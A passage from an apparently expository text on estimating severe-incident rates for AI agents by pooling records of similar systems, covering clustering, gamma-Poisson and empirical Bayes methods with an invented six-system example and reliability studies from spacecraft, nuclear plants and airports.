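Attributes measured in different units need a common scale. Suppose autonomy runs from 1 to 10 and coupling is a count of connected systems that runs from 5 to 500. The differences in coupling would swamp those in autonomy. The usual remedy is to subtract the attribute's mean m from each score x and divide by its standard deviation s:

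z = (x − m) / s

The distance between systems A and B is then the straight-line distance between their scores:

d(A, B) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

This formula gives every attribute equal weight, which is itself a choice. If an analyst includes two attributes that measure nearly the same thing, such as autonomy and the number of actions an agent takes without approval, that feature counts twice. The formula also treats the step from 1 to 2 on a scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is justified for few scales of this kind.

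The following data are invented. Autonomy and coupling are scores from 1 to 10.

| System | Autonomy | Coupling | Severe incidents | System-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 400 |
| S2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 500 |
| S3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 900 |
| S4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 200 |
| S5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 50 |
| S6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 150 |

The new system is the hypothetical agent with 20 incident-free system-years, and it scores 7 on both attributes. The grouping uses only the two attribute columns. Both attributes have the same standard deviation, so dividing each by its standard deviation would not change the groups. The distance from S1 to S4 is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, while S4 and S6 are 1 apart.

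### Forming the groups

The most common clustering algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of groups:

1. Choose k and pick k starting centres, for example the scores of k of the systems.
2. Assign each system to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the scores of the systems assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no system changes group.

With k = 2, the algorithm finds the right groups in the invented data even from a bad start. Suppose the starting centres are S1 and S3, which belong in the same group. In the first round, S2 joins S3, while S4, S5 and S6 join S1 because they are slightly closer to it. The centres move to (6.25, 6.5) and (2.5, 2). S1 is now 5.5 from its own centre and 1.1 from the other, so it changes group. The centres then move to (7.67, 7.67) and (2.33, 2.33). No system changes group in the next round, so the algorithm stops with S1 to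 S3 in one group and S4 to S6 in the other.

On messier data, k-means can stop at a poor grouping, so analysts run it from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest W, the sum of the squared distances from each system to its group's centre.

W also helps in choosing k. It always falls as k rises and reaches zero when every system has a group of its own, so the analyst looks for the point after which it hardly falls any further. In the example, W is 88 for one group, 2.7 for two, 1.8 for three and 1.0 for four, which points clearly to two. Another common measure is the silhouette. For each system, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is

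(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette width is close to 1 for a system that fits its group well, around 0 for one on the border between groups, and 0 by convention for a system alone in its group. The average over the six systems is 0.85 with two groups and 0.47 with three.

The choice of k can change which records are in the new system's reference class. With three groups, four groupings tie for the smallest W. Two of them keep S4, S5 and S6 together. The other two put the new system with only S4 or only S5, which shrinks its reference class from 400 system-years to 200 or 50. Which of the four groupings is used depends on how the software breaks the tie.

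With two groups, the new system is 0.94 from the centre of the S4 to S6 group and 6.6 from the centre of the S1 to S3 group. It therefore joins S4 to S6, which have had six severe incidents in 400 system-years.

A system can be far from even its nearest centre. One with an autonomy score of 7 and a coupling score of 2 would be 5.7 from one centre and 4.7 from the other. K-means would put it with S1 to S3, although those systems all lie within 0.75 of their centre and have far less autonomy. To prevent this, the analyst can set a maximum distance in advance and report that any system beyond it has no reference class. Even the new system is slightly further from its centre than any of the group's members. Distance from existing groups will be a common problem with AI, because a new model often has more autonomy than any earlier one.

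### Other distances and other algorithms

Engineers also measure similarity in ways other than straight-line distance. *Reliability Assessment via Combining Data from Similar Systems* (2025), a paper on military equipment testing, lists several, including the Mahalanobis distance and the angle between two sets of scores, and warns that such measures need a lot of data.

The angle between two systems depends only on the proportions between their scores. The new system scores (7, 7) and S3 scores (2, 2), so the angle between them is zero and they count as identical, even though S3 has little autonomy and loose coupling. The angle is suitable when only the proportions matter, but here the size of the scores matters too.

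The Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlation, so two attributes that rise and fall together do not count twice. The analyst has to estimate the correlation from the data. In the six invented systems it is 0.95, almost entirely because the systems form two groups, so correcting for it removes much of the difference between the groups. S4 and S5 end up 2.2 apart even though they belong to the same group, while the new system and S3 are only 1.7 apart.

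Hierarchical clustering does not require choosing k at the start. Each system starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The analyst must define the distance between groups, for instance as the distance between their two closest members. With that definition, the invented systems merge into the same two groups as before at a distance of 1, and those two merge only at 7.1. A large gap like this is a good place to stop merging. However, this definition lets a chain of intermediate systems join two groups that have little in common. Using the average distance between the two groups' members instead reduces the problem.

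Many attributes are categories, such as whether a system serves consumers or hospitals, and k-means cannot average categories. Gower's distance handles both numbers and categories by scoring the difference between two systems on each attribute from 0 to 1, then averaging the scores. For a numeric attribute, the score is the gap between the two systems divided by the largest gap in the data. For a category, it is 0 if the systems match and 1 if they do not. Hierarchical clustering can use these distances directly.

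Chin's seven dimensions are all categories, so the distance between two of his risks is the share of dimensions on which they differ. Weapons and cyberattack differ on one of the seven (0.14), and weapons and geopolitical conflict differ on all seven. Environmental harm and geopolitical conflict differ on only two, but three of their five matches are dimensions on which Chin scored both as "variable", and sharing that score hardly makes them similar. When there are few attributes, small inconsistencies in scoring can also change the distances a lot. Two scores differ between Chin's summary table and his detailed description, which changes the distance between weapons and gradual loss of control from 4/7 to 6/7.

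### Grouping in accident research

Road-safety researchers have used clustering to estimate accident rates from real records. *Heterogeneity considerations in accident modeling* used accident data from counties, which differ in ways that can bias a single model fitted to all of them. The study sorted the observations into homogeneous clusters and fitted a separate negative binomial model to each. The negative binomial distribution is similar to the Poisson but allows counts to vary more widely. The models differed significantly between clusters, which supports grouping before estimating.

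*Developing a Clustering-Based Empirical Bayes Analysis Method for Hotspot Identification* (Zou, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) added clustering to the standard method for finding dangerous road sites, which combines a site's own crash record with the number of crashes expected from similar sites. Yannis, Papadimitriou and Antoniou studied how police enforcement against drink-driving affected accidents in Greece, and grouped the regions once by geography and once by cluster analysis. Using two groupings is a useful check, because a conclusion that holds under only one may be a product of the grouping.

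These researchers had an easier task than an analyst of AI incidents because counties and regions have accidents every year, which provides enough data to check whether the groups really differ. Eight severe incidents spread over six systems provide too little data for almost any such check.

Some engineers cluster products by how they fail instead of how they are built. In *Forecasting Failure Rates of Electronic Goods by Using Decomposition and Fuzzy Clustering*, Jónás, Árva and Tóth (2018) used the weekly failure rates of consumer electronics that had reached the end of their lives. These rates typically start high, level off, and rise again as the products wear out. The researchers described each product's curve with eight numbers, such as how steeply the rate falls at first, and clustered the products on those numbers to get a few typical curves. To forecast a product still on the market,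 they compared the known part of its failure curve with each typical curve and gave the closest matches the most weight.

Clustering systems by their failure curves is useful for a repair company that already has months of returns. A system with no failures has no curve to compare, so it cannot be clustered this way. The invented agent's 20 system-years without a failure would not show which cluster it belongs in, but its autonomy and coupling are known from the first day.

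### Weighting by similarity instead of grouping

Grouping counts a system just inside the boundary fully and one just outside it not at all. Another method uses every system's record but gives more weight to systems that are more similar to the new one. A simple weight is exp(−φd), where d is the distance to the new system and φ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With φ = 1, the weights of S4, S5 and S6 are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.24, and those of S1 to S3 are below 0.002, so the result is much the same as with two groups. With φ = 0.1, the weights of S1 to S3 rise to about 0.5 and their 1,800 system-years would strongly influence the estimate, so the choice of φ matters as much as the choice of k.

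*Reliability Assessment via Combining Data from Similar Systems* calculates the distance between two subsystems from their lists of parts. It matches each assembly in one with the most similar assembly in the other and adds up the differences in parts, giving less weight to parts buried deeper in the assembly. It then includes the resulting similarity in a regression model of failure times. It compares subsystems because two systems that differ overall may still share a part, such as the 57 mm gun fitted to two classes of American ship. The guns may work under different conditions, so engineers must also judge how much that affects each component. In the paper's illustration, this adjustment increases the distance between two subsystems from 21.7 to 36.1. For AI, such a comparison could cover the tools and permission checks around a model, but not the neural network itself.

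### A map of spacecraft

In *A Bayesian Framework for Analysis of Pseudo-Spatial Models of Comparable Engineered Systems*, Ndu (2017) asked experts for the distances between systems. Earlier reliability tools had also weighted old records by their relevance, but Ndu found that they gave no method for turning expert opinion into weights. Ndu tested the framework on 11 spacecraft that one American organisation built to nine designs over 25 years. Two of the designs flew as identical pairs.

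Ndu invited 33 of the organisation's experts to rate the similarity of all 36 pairs of designs from 1 (absolutely different) to 9 (identical), and 13 responded. Rating every pair on 42 attributes would have taken 1,512 judgements per person. The experts instead gave each pair one overall rating, with eight broad factors in mind, such as the maturity of the technology and the expertise of the team.

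Ndu averaged the ratings, used one divided by each average as the dissimilarity, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The least similar pair, with an average rating of 2.95, got a dissimilarity of 1, while a pair with an average of 5.76 got 0.27. Ndu then used nonmetric multidimensional scaling, which places the designs on a map so that the order of the distances between them matches the order of the dissimilarities as closely as possible. Because only the order matters, the steps on the experts' scale need not be equal. The fit of a three-dimensional map fell just short of the usual standard for "good".

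The prediction model assumes that the number of anomalies on a spacecraft follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, where

log λ = β₀ + β₁ · (mission days) + W(position on the map) + random error

W is an unknown adjustment that varies smoothly across the map, so designs close together get similar adjustments. The data determine how quickly this similarity decreases with distance. Ndu tested the approach on published similarity ratings of 14 colours and predicted each colour's wavelength from the others to within 5%. That is an easy case, since similar colours usually have similar wavelengths. It is much less certain that similar spacecraft have similar numbers of anomalies.

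Only five designs, flown as seven craft, had usable anomaly records. Ndu hid each design's record in turn, hiding both craft if the design had flown as a pair, and predicted it from the other designs. The simplest alternative is to predict 91 anomalies, the average of all seven craft, every time. Ndu repeated the analysis with only the panel's ten systems engineers, who knew the spacecraft as a whole.

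| Craft | Mission days | Actual anomalies | Population mean | Prediction, full panel | Prediction, systems engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3,922 | 163 | 91 | 108 | 167 |
| F | 4,088 | 224 | 91 | 168 | 158 |
| G.A | 1,673 | 16 | 91 | 10 | 12 |
| G.B | 1,673 | 14 | 91 | 10 | 12 |
| H.A | 3,808 | 67 | 91 | 64 | 65 |
| H.B | 3,118 | 31 | 91 | 50 | 49 |
| I | 5,592 | 125 | 91 | 468 | 125 |
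| Average error | | | 68 | 70 | 14 |

The full panel's map predicted anomalies more accurately than the population mean for six of the seven craft, often by a wide margin. Its error for craft I was so large that its average error across all seven was no better than the mean's. The systems engineers' map had an average error of only 14 anomalies.

The population mean is also a weak baseline because it ignores mission length. A simple base-rate estimate, calculated from Ndu's figures, multiplies the other designs' anomalies per day by each craft's mission days. Its average error is 62, slightly lower than that of the full panel's map and much higher than that of the engineers' map.

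The very large error for craft I is probably due largely to how the model treats time. In Ndu's model, each additional day multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor, so the count grows exponentially instead of in proportion to exposure. Craft I had flown 1,504 days longer than any other craft. With the β₁ estimated for that prediction, about 0.0009, those extra days multiply the expected count by almost 4, while a constant rate would have multiplied it by 1.37.

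The engineers' good result is hard to rely on. Leaving out three of the 13 experts changed the prediction for craft I from 468 to 125, which was almost exactly right. The new map also needed four dimensions for a good fit, but Ndu discarded the fourth as noise. When small changes affect a prediction this much, they could as easily make it worse, and five designs are too few to rule out luck. The experts had also worked on these spacecraft, so they may have known which ones had run into problems when they rated how similar the designs were.

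Craft I's record had changed as well. The database originally showed 8 anomalies, against an early prediction of 156. Ndu asked the chief engineer about the gap and learned that another 117 anomalies were nested inside other reports. The correction was right, but checking records only where a forecast has failed tends to make the forecast look better than it is, so an analyst should check all the records in the same way.

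The study also contains no severe incidents of the kind that matter most here. One of the nine designs failed catastrophically early in its mission, before it had produced any operating data, so Ndu could not include it among the seven craft. The predictions are for anomalies, and the seven craft had 640 of them. For events a hundred times rarer, the total would have been about six.

No choice of attributes can fully account for differences in anomaly counts. H.A and H.B were built to the same design and occupy the same point on the map, yet H.A had 67 anomalies and H.B had 31. Controllers lost contact with H.B for 690 days, but even with that time excluded, H.A had about 1.8 times as many anomalies per day.

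## How does a group's record become a rate for the new system?

Systems S4, S5 and S6, the invented group that the new agent belongs to, have had six severe incidents in 400 system-years. The agent has had none in 20. An analyst can combine these records in three ways. *No pooling* uses only the agent's own 20 system-years. *Complete pooling* treats the agent as identical to the systems in the group and counts all their exposure. *Partial pooling* assumes that the agent has its own rate, which is probably close to the group's. The same formula works for all three methods, which differ only in how much weight they give the group's record.

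### The gamma-Poisson update

The formula starts from a prior for the rate, usually a gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates and has two parameters, a and b. Its density at a rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · exp(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b and its standard deviation is √a/b. Suppose a system then has x incidents in T units of exposure. Under the Poisson model, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^x · exp(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

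λ^(a−1) · exp(−bλ) · λ^x · exp(−λT) = λ^(a+x−1) · exp(−(b+T)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, so the update changes Gamma(*a*, *b*) to Gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + *T*). A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior therefore has the same influence as a record of *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure.

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

(a + x)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] · (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] · (x/T)

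The two weights add up to one, so the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the observed rate. The weights are equal when the system's own exposure T reaches b, and after that the observed rate has the larger weight.

*A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003) shows the same shift with a different kind of prior. In its made-up example, one plant has had no failures and four others fail often. When the failure-free plant has run for 100 hours, including the other four plants' records raises its estimated failure rate by 18%. After 1,000 hours the increase is 5%, and after 10,000 hours it is practically zero.

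### Three estimates for the same agent

The analyst still needs a prior before adding anyone's record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well data can distinguish one rate from another close to it. For a Poisson rate λ, it is proportional to 1/√λ. In gamma notation that is Gamma(0.5, 0), or half an incident in no exposure. Its main advantage is that an analyst who works with the average time between incidents gets the same answer as one who works with the rate. It is not a true probability distribution, because its total over all rates is infinite, but adding any amount of exposure turns it into one.

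Under complete pooling, updating the Jeffreys prior on the group's six incidents in 400 system-years gives a Gamma(6.5, 400) posterior. Its mean is 0.016 severe incidents per system-year, and its 90% credible interval runs from 0.007 to 0.028. This posterior would be the right prior for the new agent if the agent were identical to the group in everything that affects the rate.

If the agent is merely similar, the analyst can discount the group's record. Giving the record a quarter of its weight reduces it to 1.5 incidents in 100 system-years, which gives Gamma(2, 100), with a mean of 0.020 and a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.047. Adding the agent's own 20 system-years without an incident gives Gamma(2, 120).

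| Use of the group's record | Posterior after the agent's 20 clean system-years | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no pooling) | Gamma(0.5, 20) | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.096 |
| A quarter of its weight | Gamma(2, 120) | 0.017 | 0.003 to 0.040 |
| Full weight (complete pooling) | Gamma(6.5, 420) | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.027 |

The three means are fairly close, but the intervals differ greatly in width. Without the group's record, the highest plausible rate is nearly a thousand times the lowest. With the discounted record it is about thirteen times the lowest, and with complete pooling about four times.

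Discounting raised the prior mean from 0.016 to 0.020, although the group's observed rate stayed the same. The increase comes from the half incident in the Jeffreys prior, which adds about 0.001 to the rate when spread over 400 system-years and 0.005 when spread over 100. To avoid this, an analyst can leave out the half incident and use Gamma(1.5, 100), which has a mean of 0.015.

The weight also determines how quickly new evidence can correct a bad choice of group. Suppose the agent has two severe incidents in its next 20 system-years, so its own observed rate is 0.05. The estimate rises to 4/140, or 0.029, with the discounted record, but only to 8.5/440, or 0.019, with complete pooling.

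An insurer may care more about the number of incidents than about the rate. Under a Gamma(a, b) distribution, the chance of no incident in the next t units of exposure is

(b/(b + t))^a

If the rate has a Gamma(2, 120) distribution, the chance of no incidents in the next 100 system-years is (120/220)², or about 30%, so the chance of at least one is 70%. Putting the mean rate of 0.017 into the Poisson formula would give 81%. It would also give a 3% chance of five or more incidents, when the correct figure is 7%. Uncertainty about the rate makes both no incidents and many incidents more likely. Counts with a gamma-distributed rate follow the negative binomial distribution, which is one reason accident researchers often use it.

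### Estimating how much systems differ

The analyst chose the quarter weight used so far. With records from enough systems, they can estimate the weight from the data instead. The group's record should get a high weight if the existing systems have nearly equal rates, since a new system of the same kind probably has a similar rate, but a low weight if those rates vary widely, since the record is then little help in predicting the new system's rate.

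Observed rates differ by chance even when the true rates are equal, so the analyst has to subtract the chance variation. For systems with equal exposure T and an average observed rate m, the steps are

V = (variance of the observed rates) − m/T

a = m²/V, b = m/V

Here m/T is the variance that the Poisson model predicts from chance alone, and V is an estimate of how much the true rates vary. As evidence about a new system, the group's record is worth b units of exposure, and b is small when V is large.

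This method, called *empirical Bayes*, estimates the prior from the other systems' data and then treats that prior as known. A *hierarchical model* also puts a probability distribution on a and b, so uncertainty about how much systems differ widens the final interval.

Both methods assume that the systems are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the incident counts, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one system than from another. Their true rates can still differ. But if the analyst knows that S5 has weaker permission checks than S4 and S6, the three are not exchangeable, and the model should include that difference as a variable. Analysts group systems by attributes to make exchangeability plausible within each group.

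The observed rates for S4, S5 and S6 are 0.015, 0.020 and 0.013. These are closer together than chance alone would usually make them, so the estimate of V is negative and the analyst has to set it to zero. Under empirical Bayes, this means complete pooling. But six incidents in three systems are too few to detect any difference that isn't huge, so an analyst could reasonably keep the discount.

*A Shrinkage Approach for Failure Rate Estimation of Rare Events* (Xiao and Xie, 2016) uses a similar weighted average for highly reliable systems, whose individual estimates are often zero. In most of the paper's simulations, this average was more accurate than the alternatives if some of the systems had failed.

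Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, applied the idea to a new design with almost no record. A one-shot device is used only once, and either works or fails. They and the manufacturer's engineers listed 31 basic failures that could stop the device from working. For 23 of these, the engineers identified earlier designs with relevant records. The manufacturer's experts estimated the probabilities of six others, and the estimates for the last two came from a handbook and from other analysts. The pool also provided a probability above zero for failures that had never happened in the earlier designs.

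In the published results, which Quigley and colleagues disguised for confidentiality, the device has a 92% chance of working. The failures that contribute most to the remaining 8% had no historical data, and reviewers of the design changes had raised concerns about them. The old records therefore covered most of the listed failures but not the most important ones. The same problem could easily arise with an AI agent that has a new kind of tool access.

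Quigley and colleagues also warn that an analyst can manipulate the result by choosing which events to pool. Adding events with very low probabilities lowers the pool's average and, with it, every estimate. The method partly corrects for this, because a more varied pool gives more weight to each event's own record. But a completely new system has no record, so the correction doesn't apply to it. In the invented example, adding S1 to S3 to the pool would cut the base rate from 0.015 to 8/2,200, or 0.0036.

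If the data used to fit the prior include the system of interest, that system's record counts twice, once in the prior and once in the update. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues criticize an empirical Bayes method that Vaurio proposed in 1987 for this double counting. They also point out that the method cannot be used when no plant has failed or when there are only two plants.

Bunea and colleagues tested Vaurio's method on six plants that had each run for 10,000 hours. Five had five failures each, and the plant of interest had none. Vaurio's method put the clean plant's rate at 5.8 failures per 100,000 hours, while their own model put it at 13. The gap matters because a new AI system usually has a clean record while similar systems have had failures. Neither figure is clearly right, because the six counts have a mean and variance of 4.2, which is as much variation as chance alone would produce.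 An analyst who subtracted the chance variation would find no difference between the plants, pool them completely and estimate a rate of 42. For a new AI system, the analyst can at least avoid counting its record twice by leaving it out when fitting the prior.

### Loss of power at American nuclear plants

American nuclear risk analysts routinely choose between complete and partial pooling. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) estimates how often a reactor loses all outside electricity to its safety systems and has to rely on its emergency generators, based on the records of all US commercial plants from 2009 to 2023. For each type of event, Johnson and Ma pooled the plants' records completely, starting from the Jeffreys prior, unless a test showed that the plants differed significantly. In that case they used empirical Bayes, which pools the records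 partially.

| Events while the reactor was operating | Method | Distribution | Mean per reactor-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults within the plant | Complete pooling | Gamma(6.50, 1362.25) | 0.0048 | 0.0022 to 0.0082 |
| Weather | Empirical Bayes | Gamma(0.62, 83.54) | 0.0074 | 0.0001 to 0.026 |
| All causes | Empirical Bayes | Gamma(1.05, 44.45) | 0.024 | 0.0014 to 0.070 |

Faults within the plant caused six events in 1,362 reactor-years, so the distribution has the same first parameter as the invented group's. For all causes together, the plants differed, so the industry's 1,362 reactor-years count for only 44 as a prior for a single plant, or about 3% of their nominal weight. If Johnson and Ma had pooled all causes completely, the 90% interval would have run from about 0.017 to 0.031.

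The difference affects how much good performance lowers a plant's estimated rate. Under the empirical Bayes prior, another 15 reactor-years without an event would lower a plant's estimate from 0.024 to 0.018. Under complete pooling, the estimate would fall by about 1%.

The quarter weight in the invented example is therefore much higher than the 3% for power losses from all causes, even though that 3% comes from reactors that share a regulator and a mature technology. The quarter weight is lower than the full weight for faults within the plant, but the test behind the full weight used only six events from the whole industry. Such a test can detect only large differences between plants, so passing it is weak evidence that the plants are alike.

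The events were also not all independent. On six occasions, a single incident cut the power to more than one reactor at the same site, producing 13 of the 43 events in operation and shutdown combined. Johnson and Ma mostly treated the 13 as separate, but they also considered other approaches. Counting each occasion once would leave 36 independent events. The same problem arises with AI installations that share a model.

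Johnson and Ma intend their distributions as priors that analysts can update with a plant's own data. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used industry-average gamma distributions as inputs to its plant risk models.

### The German two-stage model and its critics

Germany's nuclear reliability database, ZEDB, and its Swedish counterpart, the T-Book, use hierarchical models. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) reports that these have become standard practice there. Each plant's failure rate comes from a shared distribution with unknown parameters q. A second distribution, the *hyperprior*, describes what the analyst believes about q before seeing any data.

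In an earlier version of the review, Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, set out two independence assumptions behind the model:

- Once q is known, a plant's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and records.
- Once a plant's own rate is known, its number of failures is independent of q and of everything at the other plants.

Together they give the posterior for the plant of interest, plant 0:

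p(λ₀ | all records) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀) · ∫ p(λ₀ | q) · P(x₁ | q) · … · P(xₙ | q) · p(q) dq

In words, each possible q gives a prior for plant 0. The analyst averages these priors, weighting each by the hyperprior on q and by how well that q explains the other plants' records, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the average on plant 0's own failures. The other plants' records affect the result only through q, so they would make no difference if the analyst already knew q exactly.

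Hofer and others argued in the late 1990s that such models rest on a "wrong chance mechanism", and Hofer proposed a different formula. Bunea and colleagues replied that his formula combines contradictory assumptions, because it treats the plants' rates as independent only once q is known in one place and as independent outright in another. If both were true, the rates could not depend on q, and we could learn nothing about one plant from another's record. If Hofer applied the first assumption consistently, his formula would reduce to the standard one. This algebra answers Hofer's objection, and Bunea and colleagues consider the standard assumptions reasonable for nuclear plants.

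The assumptions are harder to defend for AI. If S4 and S6 run on the same underlying AI model, a newly discovered attack on it could cause incidents in both in the same month, so their counts would be linked even if the analyst knew both rates. To account for this, the analyst would need a statistical model in which one cause can produce several incidents at once. If one company built S4 and S5, their rates may be closer to each other than to S6's. The analyst can account for this by adding a layer to the statistical model that groups systems by developer.

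Bunea and colleagues were more worried about the hyperprior. More operating time makes each plant's rate more certain, but it doesn't add plants. With about ten plants, even knowing every rate exactly would not outweigh the hyperprior. The hyperprior matters even more with three systems, as in the invented group.

Using a gamma as the shared distribution also creates a computational problem. The data do not determine a best pair of values for a and b, because an unlimited range of pairs fits almost equally well. The software has to cut this range off somewhere, and earlier tests found that the choice of cut-off could change the median and the upper limit by up to a factor of five. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, avoids much of this problem because it usually has a clear best fit.

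The choice between gamma and lognormal also changes the answer. ZEDB's estimates for three sets of plants show how much:

| Plants in the data set | Failures | Total hours | Median per 100,000 hours, gamma | Median per 100,000 hours, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 288,000 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 54,000 | 17.2 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 17,000 | 25.8 | 6.2 |

With 12 plants and 18 failures, the two distributions give medians within 20% of each other. With three plants and one failure, the medians differ by a factor of four, even though both are calculated from the same records. Both distributions are reasonable choices, and one failure is too little data to tell which is better.

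### Runway incursions at 565 airports

The method is much more stable with hundreds of sites. A runway incursion is the wrongful presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the part of an airfield reserved for take-off and landing. In *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, Kolomiiets (2026) compared 565 American airports with control towers, using 27,079 incursions and 920 million take-offs, landings and other operations from fiscal years 2008 to 2024. The overall rate was 29.4 incursions per million operations, but 41% of the airport-years had none.

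The model is hierarchical, with a negative binomial distribution for the yearly counts:

log(expected incursions) = log(operations) + constant + airport effect + year effect + traffic mix

In the model, the airport effects follow a bell curve. Its standard deviation, estimated from the data, is 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, so an airport one standard deviation above the average has about 2.8 times the average rate. With differences this large, complete pooling would give badly wrong rates for many airports.

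Kolomiiets also calculated simpler empirical Bayes estimates, in which the expected count for an airport is

w · μ + (1 − w) · y, with w = 1/(1 + μ/φ)

Here y is the airport's observed count, μ is the count the model predicts from the airport's traffic, and φ measures how closely airports follow the prediction. The formula is the gamma-Poisson average in different notation. If φ were 3, an airport with three predicted incursions would get an estimate halfway between the prediction and its own count, while an airport with 60 predicted incursions would get an estimate that gives 95% of the weight to its own count.

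The two methods ranked the airports almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999. The hierarchical model gave 199 airports at least a 90% probability of being above the median, and 190 of them were also among the 199 with the highest rates under empirical Bayes. With 565 airports, the choice between the methods therefore hardly matters. The hierarchical model's main advantage is that it shows how uncertain each rank is. At the median airport, the 90% interval for the rank spans 134 places.

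Raw counts would have been a poor guide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists a location as a problem if it has three or more incursions in a calendar year or averages at least one a year over a decade. Of the 77 airports with a listed location, 19 cannot be distinguished from a typical airport once the model accounts for traffic and chance. Another 140 airports have no listed location but are probably above the median by the model's estimate.

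The definition of exposure affected which airports were flagged far more than the statistical choices did. Doubling or halving the scale of the prior for the airport differences moved one or two airports into or out of the flagged set. Counting only flights that leave the local area, which excludes training circuits, moved 66. Kolomiiets also found that incursions rise less than proportionally with traffic. Doubling an airport's operations goes with about 60% to 80% more incursions, so dividing by operations makes busy airports look safer than they are and quiet ones more dangerous.

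The findings on severity matter most for an analyst of rare severe events. The FAA puts only 0.9% of incursions in its two most serious categories, which include narrowly avoided collisions. How often an airport has incursions was only weakly correlated with how severe they tend to be (−0.08, with a 90% interval from −0.14 to −0.02). The kind of error was much more informative about severity than the airport was. The odds that an incursion was in the top two categories were almost five times as high for controllers' errors as for pilots'.

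The airport results show that a precise estimate of the rate of minor incidents can be nearly useless for finding where severe ones will happen. An analyst may want to pool minor AI incidents because they are much more common than severe ones, but should first check whether the two rates rise and fall together in systems that have had both.

The study is a preprint by a single author at a flight-data website, and it lacks some of its planned checks. Airports also differ in how well they detect and report incursions, and the model cannot separate these differences from real differences in safety.

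### When later systems improve on earlier ones

Exchangeability fails when the systems have a known order. Engineers study the failures of one generation and correct some of them in the next, so a rate from old systems tends to be too high for a new one. In *Bayesian Analysis of Learning in Risk Analyses*, Hora and Iman (1987) estimated the failure probability of a new system by modelling how failure rates change from one system to the next similar one, whereas learning curves usually describe how one component improves over time.

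A simple model of this kind assumes that each generation multiplies the rate by the same factor r:

λ_g = λ₁ · r^(g−1)

Here λ_g is the rate in generation g. With r = 0.8, each generation has 20% fewer severe incidents per system-year than the one before. The analyst estimates r together with the other parameters and can still let rates differ between systems of the same generation. The systems then need to be exchangeable only after adjusting for generation, which is a much weaker assumption.

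Suppose S4 to S6 are two generations older than the new agent and r is 0.8. The new agent's expected rate is then 0.8² = 0.64 times theirs, so the prior changes from Gamma(2, 100) to Gamma(2, 156). After 20 system-years without an incident, the mean rate is 0.011 per system-year, compared with 0.017 without the adjustment.

New rockets add a complication because their makers also learn during the first launches. In *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005) estimated the chance of failure in the early launches of new vehicles with few or no past launches. They used data from comparable vehicles, with a quality index to separate experienced manufacturers from inexperienced ones. The model treats the two categories differently for the first few launches, then pools them once the newcomers have gained experience. Johnson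 and colleagues offered it as an illustration that relies on many assumptions, and neither the FAA nor the US Air Force endorsed the results.

Learning within a system's life biases the estimate in the opposite direction from learning between generations. If S4 to S6 had most of their incidents in their first months and few in the years after, their average of 0.015 would be too low for a new agent's first months, even if the new agent were a better design. An analyst with dated records can avoid this bias by comparing systems at the same age.

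Trends in the records can help estimate r, but they can also mislead. In the American nuclear data, power losses during reactor operation became less frequent between 2014 and 2023, so the 15-year average probably overstates the current rate. The recorded rate of runway incursions rose from 18.8 per million operations in 2008 to 47.5 in 2017, then fell to 28.6 in 2024. Some of the peak came from events with unusual or missing type codes. When Kolomiiets extended the data back to 2002, the 2008 change of definition appeared to have multiplied the recorded rate by 2.2, so a learning model that didn't account for the change would have shown a sudden, false increase in danger.

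For AI, r may even be above 1. Developers fix known flaws between versions, but they also give new versions more autonomy and access to more systems. If each generation raised the rate by 20%, the new agent's estimate after 20 clean system-years would be 0.022, about twice the 0.011 for a 20% reduction. S4 to S6 all belong to the same generation in this example, so the analyst can't estimate r from their records and would have to base it on what the developers changed.

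## How should expert judgement change the estimate?

The records of S4 to S6 are a good guide to the new agent only if autonomy and coupling capture everything that affects its rate. Experts may know of other differences. Suppose the new agent can make payments, which none of the older systems could do. An analyst can use such knowledge in three ways, and should ask about each separately:

- **Similarity.** Experts judge which systems resemble the new one, as the spacecraft engineers did for Ndu. Their answers determine which records count.
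- **A prior.** Experts supply a rate where no relevant record exists.
- **An adjustment.** Experts state how the new system's rate differs from its group's.

An expert asked only for the new agent's rate has to do all three at once. If the answer is high, nobody can tell whether the expert distrusts AI agents in general or has found a weakness in this one.

Quigley and colleagues needed priors for six of the 31 basic failures in their one-shot device. They asked the manufacturer's engineers how many failures they would expect in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 devices, how few would surprise them and how many would disappoint them. The researchers treated the answers as the 50%, 5% and 95% points of a distribution. Most people find a count of devices easier to picture than a probability of 0.001. The client's staff were still uncomfortable giving numbers, so these judgements came from the manufacturer,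 which had an interest in the device looking reliable.

### A multiplier on the group's rate

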